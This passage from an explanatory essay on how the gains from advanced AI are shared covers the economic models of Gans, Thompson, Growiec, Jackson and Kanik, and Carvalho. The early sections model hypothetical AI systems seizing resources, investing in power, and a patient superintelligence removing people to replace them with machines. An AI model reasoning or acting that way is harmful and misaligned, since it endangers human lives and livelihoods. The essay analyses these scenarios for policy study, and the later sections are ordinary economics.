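In the results so far, AI systems or their owners must pay for land, machines and labour, which protects the people who supply them. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, drops this assumption. He uses an economic model called the jungle, in which agents use power to take things instead of trading voluntarily. A stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one without giving anything up, and weaker agents can't join forces.

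If an AI is the strongest agent and can always use more resources, it takes everything. Suppose there are 100 units of resources. If the AI can use only 60, it takes those and leaves 40. If it can use all 100, people get nothing. This outcome doesn't require the AI to be hostile, and nothing people could offer it in trade changes it.

An AI with limited wants may come to want more. Gans uses the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. At first, it can use only certain metals and leaves everything else alone. But it can invest in ways to make paperclips from other materials, and it keeps doing so as long as each unit it spends gives it access to more than one new unit. It may eventually have a use for everything.

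The AI also has to spend resources to become strong. In a simplified version of Gans's argument, ten people each own 10 units, and the AI starts with nothing. It can take the weakest person's 10 units without spending anything, but it must spend another 8 units to become strong enough to rob each of the others. Each of those robberies leaves it 2 units better off, so it continues until it has robbed everyone. It ends up with 28 units, having spent the other 72 on gaining power. If it had to spend 12 units per person instead of 8, it would stop after the first person.

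Gans then argues that the AI might choose not to seek power. He assumes that it can improve itself only by creating specialised AI systems, and that to gain power it would need to create one that specialises in gaining power. That system would become stronger than its creator and want resources for its own goal. The paperclip AI would lose everything to it, as people fear they will to the paperclip AI. The paperclip AI therefore never creates such a system, and gets its resources only through voluntary trade.

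This reassurance depends mainly on the assumption that an AI can't make itself more powerful while keeping its original goal. Gans accepts that the danger returns if it can, and he leaves open which is more likely. His result also covers only the choices of AI systems that don't already seek power, so a person could still build one that does.

Gans also concludes that people can't be worse off if the AI gets everything through voluntary trade, but the farmers are a counterexample. Their landlords leased land to the AI companies voluntarily, and the farmers still lost half their earnings.

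### Why a strong agent might hold back

Thompson considers a harder case than Gans does, in which a superintelligence can control any AI it creates and is too strong for people to punish. It may still not take everything, because people have to keep producing what it takes. In the jungle, by contrast, the resources already exist, so the AI loses nothing by taking them all at once.

Competition among AIs is one thing that can limit how much they take from people. Thompson imagines several equally strong superintelligences, each controlling its own area. If one of them steals everything, some people move to a rival's area and take their ability to produce with them. The superintelligence can avoid losing them by taking less.

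Suppose a superintelligence could take 100 units this year, but only 40 a year afterwards because people would leave. Alternatively, it could take 60 every year, and they would stay. With a yearly discount factor of D, moderate taking is better if

60/(1 − D) ≥ 100 + 40D/(1 − D)

This is true when D is at least ⅔. At 0.9, for example, moderate taking is worth 600 and stealing everything is worth 460.

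Rivalry protects people only if they can move, the superintelligences don't cooperate, and at least one rival would take less. People also can't take their land with them, so the threat of leaving might not restrain a superintelligence that mainly wanted the land.

A superintelligence with no rivals benefits from what people produce, so if it is patient, it taxes them instead of taking everything. The calculation is the same as before, except that the loss comes from people producing less instead of leaving. Thompson warns that designing AI to care only about the short term could make it more likely to take everything at once.

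Both kinds of restraint depend on human production being worth preserving. Thompson bases that claim on comparative advantage, as in his zinc example. But people also occupy land and use energy, and in his model the superintelligence can't replace them and use those resources itself.

If a superintelligence could replace people with machines, patience might make things worse for them. Suppose it collects 60 units a year in tax. It could instead spend 200 units once to remove the people and run the land with machines, which would bring in 70 units a year starting the following year. The extra 10 units a year are worth the cost if its discount factor is at least about 0.952. A superintelligence with a discount factor of 0.9 would therefore keep taxing people, while a more patient one, with a factor of 0.99, would replace them.

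## What decides how the gains from AI are shared?

When AI companies bid for farmland in the earlier example, the landlords' income doubled and the farmers' income halved. The farmers were as skilled as before, but they lost income because other people owned the fields. Ownership of AI matters too, because an AI system's earnings go to its owner. A person whose work nobody wants to buy can still gain from AI by owning part of it or by receiving money from a government that taxes it.

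People can also gain without owning anything. They may pay less for an AI service than it is worth to them, or use a discovery that someone made with AI and then published. How much they gain this way depends on prices, access to the best systems, and what AI's owners choose to share.

### Who owns the capital

Suppose 100 people produce $10,000 worth of goods a day. They earn $80 each in wages, or $8,000 in total, and the other $2,000 goes to the owners of capital, such as machines and buildings. AI then triples output to $30,000. Wages fall to $30 per person, and the owners of capital, which now includes the AI systems, receive the other $27,000.

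| Daily income per person | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if all own equal shares | $100 | $300 |
| Each of the 90 non-owners, if ten people own everything | $80 | $30 |
| Each of the ten owners | $280 | $2,730 |

The technology and the wages are the same in both cases. Everyone's income triples despite the lower wage when ownership is equal, but 90 people lose more than 60% of their income when it is concentrated.

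A public fund could make up this loss. If it owned about 18.5% of the capital and paid everyone an equal dividend, each person would get $50 a day, the amount they had lost in wages. The ten private owners would still have about $2,280 each, eight times as much as before AI. An 18.5% tax on capital income could fund a basic income (a regular payment to everyone) with the same effect, as long as the tax didn't change how much people invested.

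In this example, inequality rises even though nobody's share of the capital changes. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect the same to happen in real economies. Everyone has one brain, which limits how much the ability to earn wages varies between people. Capital ownership varies far more, because people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. As income moves from wages to capital, the distribution of income comes to resemble the distribution of capital.

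Their equations show how strong this effect can be. They measure inequality by the variance of people's incomes relative to the average, and each type of income adds to the variance in proportion to the square of its share of total income. In the example, capital's share rises 4.5-fold, from 20% to 90%, so capital adds about 20 times as much to the variance.

Growiec and colleagues also cite US figures for the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. In the table's second case, where ten people out of 100 own all the capital, the coefficient for capital is 0.9. Capital in that case is therefore about as unequally owned as US shares are today, and more unequally owned than US wealth overall.

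The type of capital also matters. Growiec and colleagues expect the computers and robots that AI runs on to be scarcer than AI software, which owners can copy onto any available machine. They predict almost all income would eventually go to the owners of this hardware. A public fund that held shares only in AI developers might then receive very little. But they also think AI software tends towards monopoly, which could let developers keep more. A fund that held some of every type of capital, including land and energy, wouldn't need to predict which group would gain more.

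How the gains are shared also depends on where AI's owners live. Growiec and colleagues point out that it makes no difference to a country's people whether foreign owners receive AI's profits or AI systems keep them, as in the circulating-money model.

### How much users gain

Innovators have usually kept very little of the value they created. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that they captured about 2.2% of it in US businesses outside farming after the Second World War, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* In his estimate, innovators start with a 7% share, which shrinks over time. If a new method cut the cost of making a chair from $100 to $50, an inventor who kept 7% of the saving would sell the chair for $53.50, and the buyer would save $46.50. As rivals copied the method, the price would move closer to $50.

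This is an average over many innovations, so particular companies may keep much more. Investors have also expected companies to keep more. NBER describes a calculation in which technology companies keep 90% of the gains from faster productivity growth after 1995. Their value would then rise by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. Nordhaus's estimate suggests such expectations were far too high. Anyone who buys stock at today's prices in the hope of sharing in AI's gains runs the same risk of overpaying.

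Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated the consumer surplus from generative AI, which is the value users get from it beyond what they pay. They surveyed about 1,500 American users in July 2025 and 1,900 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum of money, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

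| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users under 65 | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen gives a newer figure of $183 billion for July 2026. His method splits the growth into the effects of more users and more value per user. Applied to the table, it attributes about $31 billion of the first increase to higher value per user, $20 billion to new users, and the remaining $5 billion to the interaction between the two. Between March and July 2026, the number of users grew but the value per user fell slightly.

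A small group of users receives most of this value. In March 2026, 12% of people refused even $500. If each of them counts as $500, they account for about $60 of the $124.50 average, while the half of users with the lowest values account for less than $6. If the survey had allowed values up to $1,000 instead of $500, the average could have been as much as $60 higher.

People who don't use generative AI get none of this surplus. About 56% of American adults used it in late 2025, so only about 28% of those under 65 valued it at more than $11.48 a month. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that how much people valued the tools was most strongly related to regular use and only weakly related to income, so the gains don't go mainly to the rich.

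They compare the surplus with $14.2 billion, an estimate of what consumers worldwide paid for these tools in 2025. On these numbers, American users received more than 90% of the combined total. Collis, one of the researchers, reached a similar result for 2024 in a set of slides, with $97 billion, or 93% of the total, going to users and about $7 billion in revenue.

These percentages are rough. They use revenue rather than profit, and a company that spends more than it earns has gained nothing from its sales so far. The $14.2 billion comes from a July 2025 forecast and leaves out what businesses pay. The other side of the comparison relies on a survey, and people may name a different price from the one they would actually accept.

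Consumer surplus also leaves out what people lose as workers. If a translator values AI tools at $50 a month but loses $1,000 a month in work because other people use them, the survey would record only the $50.

The low prices may not last. Stanford HAI, a research institute, reports that most of the tools remain free or nearly free, while AI companies' revenue and computing costs are both rising fast. Growiec and colleagues suspect that AI companies charge little now to grow quickly. If so, investors are temporarily funding part of the surplus.

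Competition could prevent a large price rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI, and people who used several tools didn't value it more than people who used one. This suggests the tools are easy to swap. But the survey question was about giving up all the tools at once, so the answers can't show how many people would switch if one company raised its price.

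Low prices help only people who have money to spend. If a worker's income falls from $80 to $30 a day, the prices of everything the worker buys must fall by 62.5% to make up for it. AI might lower the prices of legal advice or software that much, but it is less likely to do so for housing, because it cannot make more land.

### Access to the strongest systems

A low price doesn't help people whom an AI company won't serve. OpenAI, for example, has restricted the cyber features of its GPT-6 Astra model. Such restrictions can protect the public, because attackers and defenders can use the same skill to find weaknesses in software, but they also determine who benefits first.

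Who has access to AI matters even to people who never use it. Suppose two accounting firms charge $100 for a tax return that costs them almost as much to prepare, and AI cuts the cost to $40. If both firms can use the AI, competition pushes the price towards $40 and clients save up to $60 per return. If only one firm can use it, that firm can charge $99 and keep nearly all of the saving.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that AI companies could also use their control over access against firms and countries that rely on AI for much of their work. Cutting off the supply could do as much damage as a national strike. Carvalho thinks this threat would mostly disappear if AI became cheap enough to develop and run anywhere, since small organisations could then run their own systems. He adds that even then, companies that sell AI applications might grow very powerful,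 as Google and Facebook did on an internet that nobody owned.

Governments could guarantee everyone access to AI, for instance by giving people computing power. Its value would depend on whether people could sell it. Half of American users would have given up AI tools for a month for about $11, so free access to tools like today's would not replace a lost wage. Computing power that people could rent to businesses would be more like a share of capital and might provide a meaningful income.

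### Discoveries that anyone can use

The circulating-money model leaves out how a stronger agent's discoveries can help a weaker one without any trade between them. Carl and Dina each got 75 units of benefit by trading only with each other, at 3 units per dollar. Suppose the AI systems develop a better way to grow food, and someone publishes it. If the method raises Carl and Dina's benefit to 4 units per dollar, they each get 100, even though they still don't trade with the AI systems.

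The AI systems are then useful to people even in the equilibrium that the paper by Cai and co-authors is named after. How useful they are depends on the discovery. A mathematical proof or a farming technique is easy to copy, while the formula for a new drug helps only people who have the equipment to make the drug or the money to buy it. Owners may also keep a discovery secret or patent it.

No figure for consumer surplus includes these benefits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their estimate leaves out changes in the pace of scientific discovery. It also leaves out harms such as the loss of expertise when people rely on AI, so including the missing items could raise or lower the total.

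### Taxing those who gain most

In most of the examples so far, the winners are people who own things. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) consider an economy where the winners are workers, and ask how much tax those workers would have to pay to compensate the losers.

They divide workers into three groups. AI can replace some of them, such as customer service staff and translators. Others build AI, such as machine-learning engineers. The rest, such as doctors and teachers, neither build AI nor can be replaced by it, and their pay rises in line with total output.

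While AI is spreading through the economy, a replaceable worker's wage equals the cost of an AI system that does the same job, so the wage falls as AI gets cheaper. AI builders' pay rises faster than output because AI companies and other employers compete to hire them.

The table below applies the simplest version of the model, which has only replaceable workers and AI builders, in equal numbers. Only the builders make AI. The dollar figures are not in the paper. Each worker earns $100 when AI is just good enough to be worth using.

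| Productivity of AI | Replaceable worker's wage | AI builder's wage | Tax on builders that restores the others to $100 | Tax that gives both the same income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | $50 | $200 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 16 | $25 | $400 | 19% | 47% |
| 100 | $10 | $1,000 | 9% | 49.5% |

As AI improves, the tax rate needed to compensate replaceable workers for their losses rises at first and then falls. It falls because a worker can never lose more than $100, while builders' wages keep growing. Sharing the gains equally requires a tax rate that keeps rising, because the gap between the two wages keeps widening, so a government will find it increasingly hard to keep a promise of equal shares compared with a promise only to protect people from loss.

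Jackson and Kanik also find that retraining doesn't narrow the wage gap. When AI is four times as productive, builders earn four times as much as replaceable workers, however many of each there are. Extra builders produce more AI, which competes with the workers who haven't retrained. Retraining still helps the people who move into the better-paid group.

These results assume that everybody works the same amount whatever the tax, so the taxes don't reduce output. In practice, an engineer might respond to a 47% tax by working less or moving abroad. Jackson and Kanik note that the owners of other scarce inputs to AI, such as chips, energy and land, would gain for the same reason as the builders and could also be taxed. If Growiec and colleagues are right about where the income will go, the owners of hardware would eventually pay most of the tax.

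### When one company controls AI

The best policy also depends on how much AI suppliers compete. A monopolist sells less AI at a higher price, which slows the fall in replaceable workers' wages but leaves the economy with less output to share.

Early on, taxing the monopolist's profit doesn't raise enough to compensate replaceable workers fully. In the simple version of the model, when AI is four times as productive as at the start, each replaceable worker earns about $69 under monopoly, $31 less than before. The monopolist's profit is about $24 per replaceable worker, so even all of it wouldn't cover the loss. Jackson and Kanik calculate that the profit becomes large enough when AI is about 5.9 times as productive as at the start. Until then, the AI builders have to pay for part of the compensation.

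They rank three policies, all of which fully compensate replaceable workers, by the after-tax pay of AI builders. The next table shows the comparison for AI that is 16 times as productive as at the start, again with figures calculated from the model. Replaceable workers get $100 in every row.

| Policy | Total output per pair of workers | AI builder keeps | AI company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax on profit | $367 | $173 | $94 |
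| Monopoly, 50% tax on profit | $367 | $220 | $47 |
| Competition restored | $425 | $325 | $0 |

Restoring competition comes first because it increases the total gains from AI. A government could do this by capping the price of AI at its production cost. Taxing half the profit only moves money to workers from the AI company, which continues to restrict supply.

A critic could reply that companies spend heavily on developing AI because they hope for monopoly profits, and that a price cap would leave everyone with worse AI. Jackson and Kanik leave this question to future research, because their model takes improvements in AI as given. In the example, though, a monopoly with a 50% profit tax would have to raise builders' after-tax pay by almost half to give them as much as they get under competition.

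### Does sharing the gains make them smaller?

Economists often treat the size of an economy and how it is divided as separate questions. The second welfare theorem gives a reason to separate them. Under certain conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then leaving the rest to markets. An outcome is efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

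The transfers have to be lump sums, which don't depend on what people do. If the government in the example with 100 people gave everyone an equal share of the existing capital, once and without warning, nobody would have a new reason to work or invest less. A permanent tax on capital income would give people a reason to invest less, because it lowers the return they keep.

Such a tax may still be worth having. Suppose a 25% tax reduced investment enough that capital income fell from $27,000 to $20,000. It would still raise $5,000, enough to pay everyone $50 a day. If wages stayed at $30, the non-owners would be as well off as before AI. But the tax would reduce output by almost a quarter, from $30,000 to $23,000.

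Redistribution can also increase the total gains. In the circulating-money model, the 2% transfer did this by getting two agents to trade.

In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) argues that very capable AI would make the separation harder to justify. He lists seven conditions that the usual proof of the theorem would need in an economy with superintelligent systems. One is the standard requirement that suitable prices exist, and the other six concern matters that could be taken for granted in the original theorem.

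Money may not be able to compensate people for losing some rights. For example, if a person would not accept any amount of money to give up control over their own decisions, the government has to protect their right to that control directly.

AI might also change what people want. Suppose a government gives everyone $1,000 so that they can afford decent housing. The amount is enough and the market works normally, but an AI seller persuades many people to want something else before they spend the money, so the result isn't what the government planned. Perrier objects to manipulation that changes what people choose and that neither prices nor rules take into account, but not to ordinary learning or to all changes of mind.

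His remaining conditions are that the government can verify the outcome, has settled which AI systems count as having interests of their own, has a stable way to tell what those systems want, and has rules for systems that copy or rewrite themselves. A government that can't meet these conditions might still redistribute successfully, because Perrier shows only that one standard method of proof needs them. He also offers no evidence of how often they would fail. His argument still suggests that giving people cash may not be enough if AI can manipulate them.

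### Comparing the policies

The main proposals act on different parts of the problem.

| Policy | What it changes | Does it help someone with no saleable work? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund, or shares for everyone | Who owns capital | Yes | Somebody must give up the shares or pay for them |
| Cash from taxes on capital income | Who receives capital income | Yes | Investment may fall |
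| Tax on compute or AI services | The price of AI, and public revenue | Only if the government shares the revenue | People use less AI |
| Competition rules | Prices and profits | Only as a customer | It gives nobody an income |
| Guaranteed access to AI | Who can use it | A little, or more if people can rent it out | Many users value access at only a few dollars |
| Retraining | Who earns the higher wages | Only if the new skills sell | The gap in wages may stay the same |

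Growiec and colleagues argue that once AI can do all essential work, only policies that redistribute scarce capital or the income from it can reduce inequality for long. They favour giving everyone capital, and paying a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income. Taxes on wages would raise less and less revenue as labour's share of income shrank.

Jackson and Kanik, in contrast, put competition first, but the two papers disagree less than they seem to. In Jackson and Kanik's model, nobody owns land or machines, so under competition all income goes to workers, and breaking up a monopoly puts the whole gain into wages. In the economy that Growiec and colleagues expect, breaking up a monopoly would make AI cheaper but leave many people with little money to spend on it. Competition rules are more useful while most people still live on wages, and broad ownership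 matters more if they no longer can.

The government also has to acquire the shares it gives to everyone. If it buys them at market prices, it pays for the profits investors already expect, and the public gains only if AI profits turn out higher. To give people more, the government has to take shares from their current owners, require companies to issue new ones, or buy before investors realise what the companies will be worth.

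### Could people keep such policies in place?

All of these policies depend on governments being willing to adopt them and able to keep them. Carvalho doubts that governments would remain so if people lost their economic importance. European elites in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries accepted wider voting rights and transfers to the poor partly because they feared unrest, which threatened their safety and disrupted industry. They also needed healthy, educated workers. AI and robots could do the work instead, and AI could help governments suppress dissent or distract people from politics. Elites would then have no self-interested reason to support a basic income.

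Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, though one of its early stages seems more likely. If many people lose their jobs, governments collect less income tax just when more people need support. Governments would then depend on taxes from a few AI companies, which could demand a say in how the money was spent. Countries without large AI companies would be in a weaker position, because a foreign company can shift its profits to a tax haven by charging its local branches for the use of its technology.

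Retired people are a possible counterexample, since many countries pay them generous pensions even though they no longer work. But pensioners vote, and most workers support pensions because they expect to need one. If most adults had no work, the owners of AI wouldn't have the same motive to support a basic income, because they would never expect to need it. People without work could still vote, so much would depend on whether elections still decided policy.

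Companies' need for customers wouldn't necessarily force AI's owners to share their gains. The income that workers lose goes to owners, who can spend it on goods for themselves or on more data centres. An economy can keep running this way with few ordinary customers, although a sudden change could still cause a slump. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) predicts that falling wages would leave companies producing more while fewer people could afford to buy, and it calls for a basic income, public ownership and taxes on AI capital. Its proof that wages fall to zero contains an error, because its own formula implies that the wage rises as the number of workers shrinks.

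A stronger reply to Carvalho is that compensating replaceable workers could become cheaper for owners. In the simple version of Jackson and Kanik's model, the tax needed to do this falls from 25% to 9% as AI improves. Owners who would fight a 25% tax might put up with 9%, out of sympathy or to avoid trouble. But if Carvalho is right, their reasons to pay anything would weaken at the same time, and neither model shows which change would be faster.

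The two arguments also imply a problem of timing. People have the most political power while employers still need them, but a monopolist's profits may not be large enough to pay for compensation until people have lost that power. A government could avoid this by giving everyone shares in the company early, while they are still cheap, so that it wouldn't need to pass a new tax later.

Carvalho also wants governments to act early, before powerful groups know exactly what they stand to lose. He wants competition authorities to focus less on consumer prices and more on how much of the economy one company controls, and he wants advanced countries outside the United States to build their own AI systems. He suggests choosing some legislators by lot. These legislators would have no campaign donors to please, though AI companies could still lobby them once they took office.

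Shares in AI may be harder to take away than a basic income. A government can cut a payment in its next budget, but people can usually challenge the seizure of their property in court. This protection is weaker if the courts lose their independence. And if people could sell their shares, many would do so when short of money, and within a generation a few buyers might own most of them again. A public fund that pays dividends and never sells its shares avoids this, but it gives its managers control over a large part of the economy.
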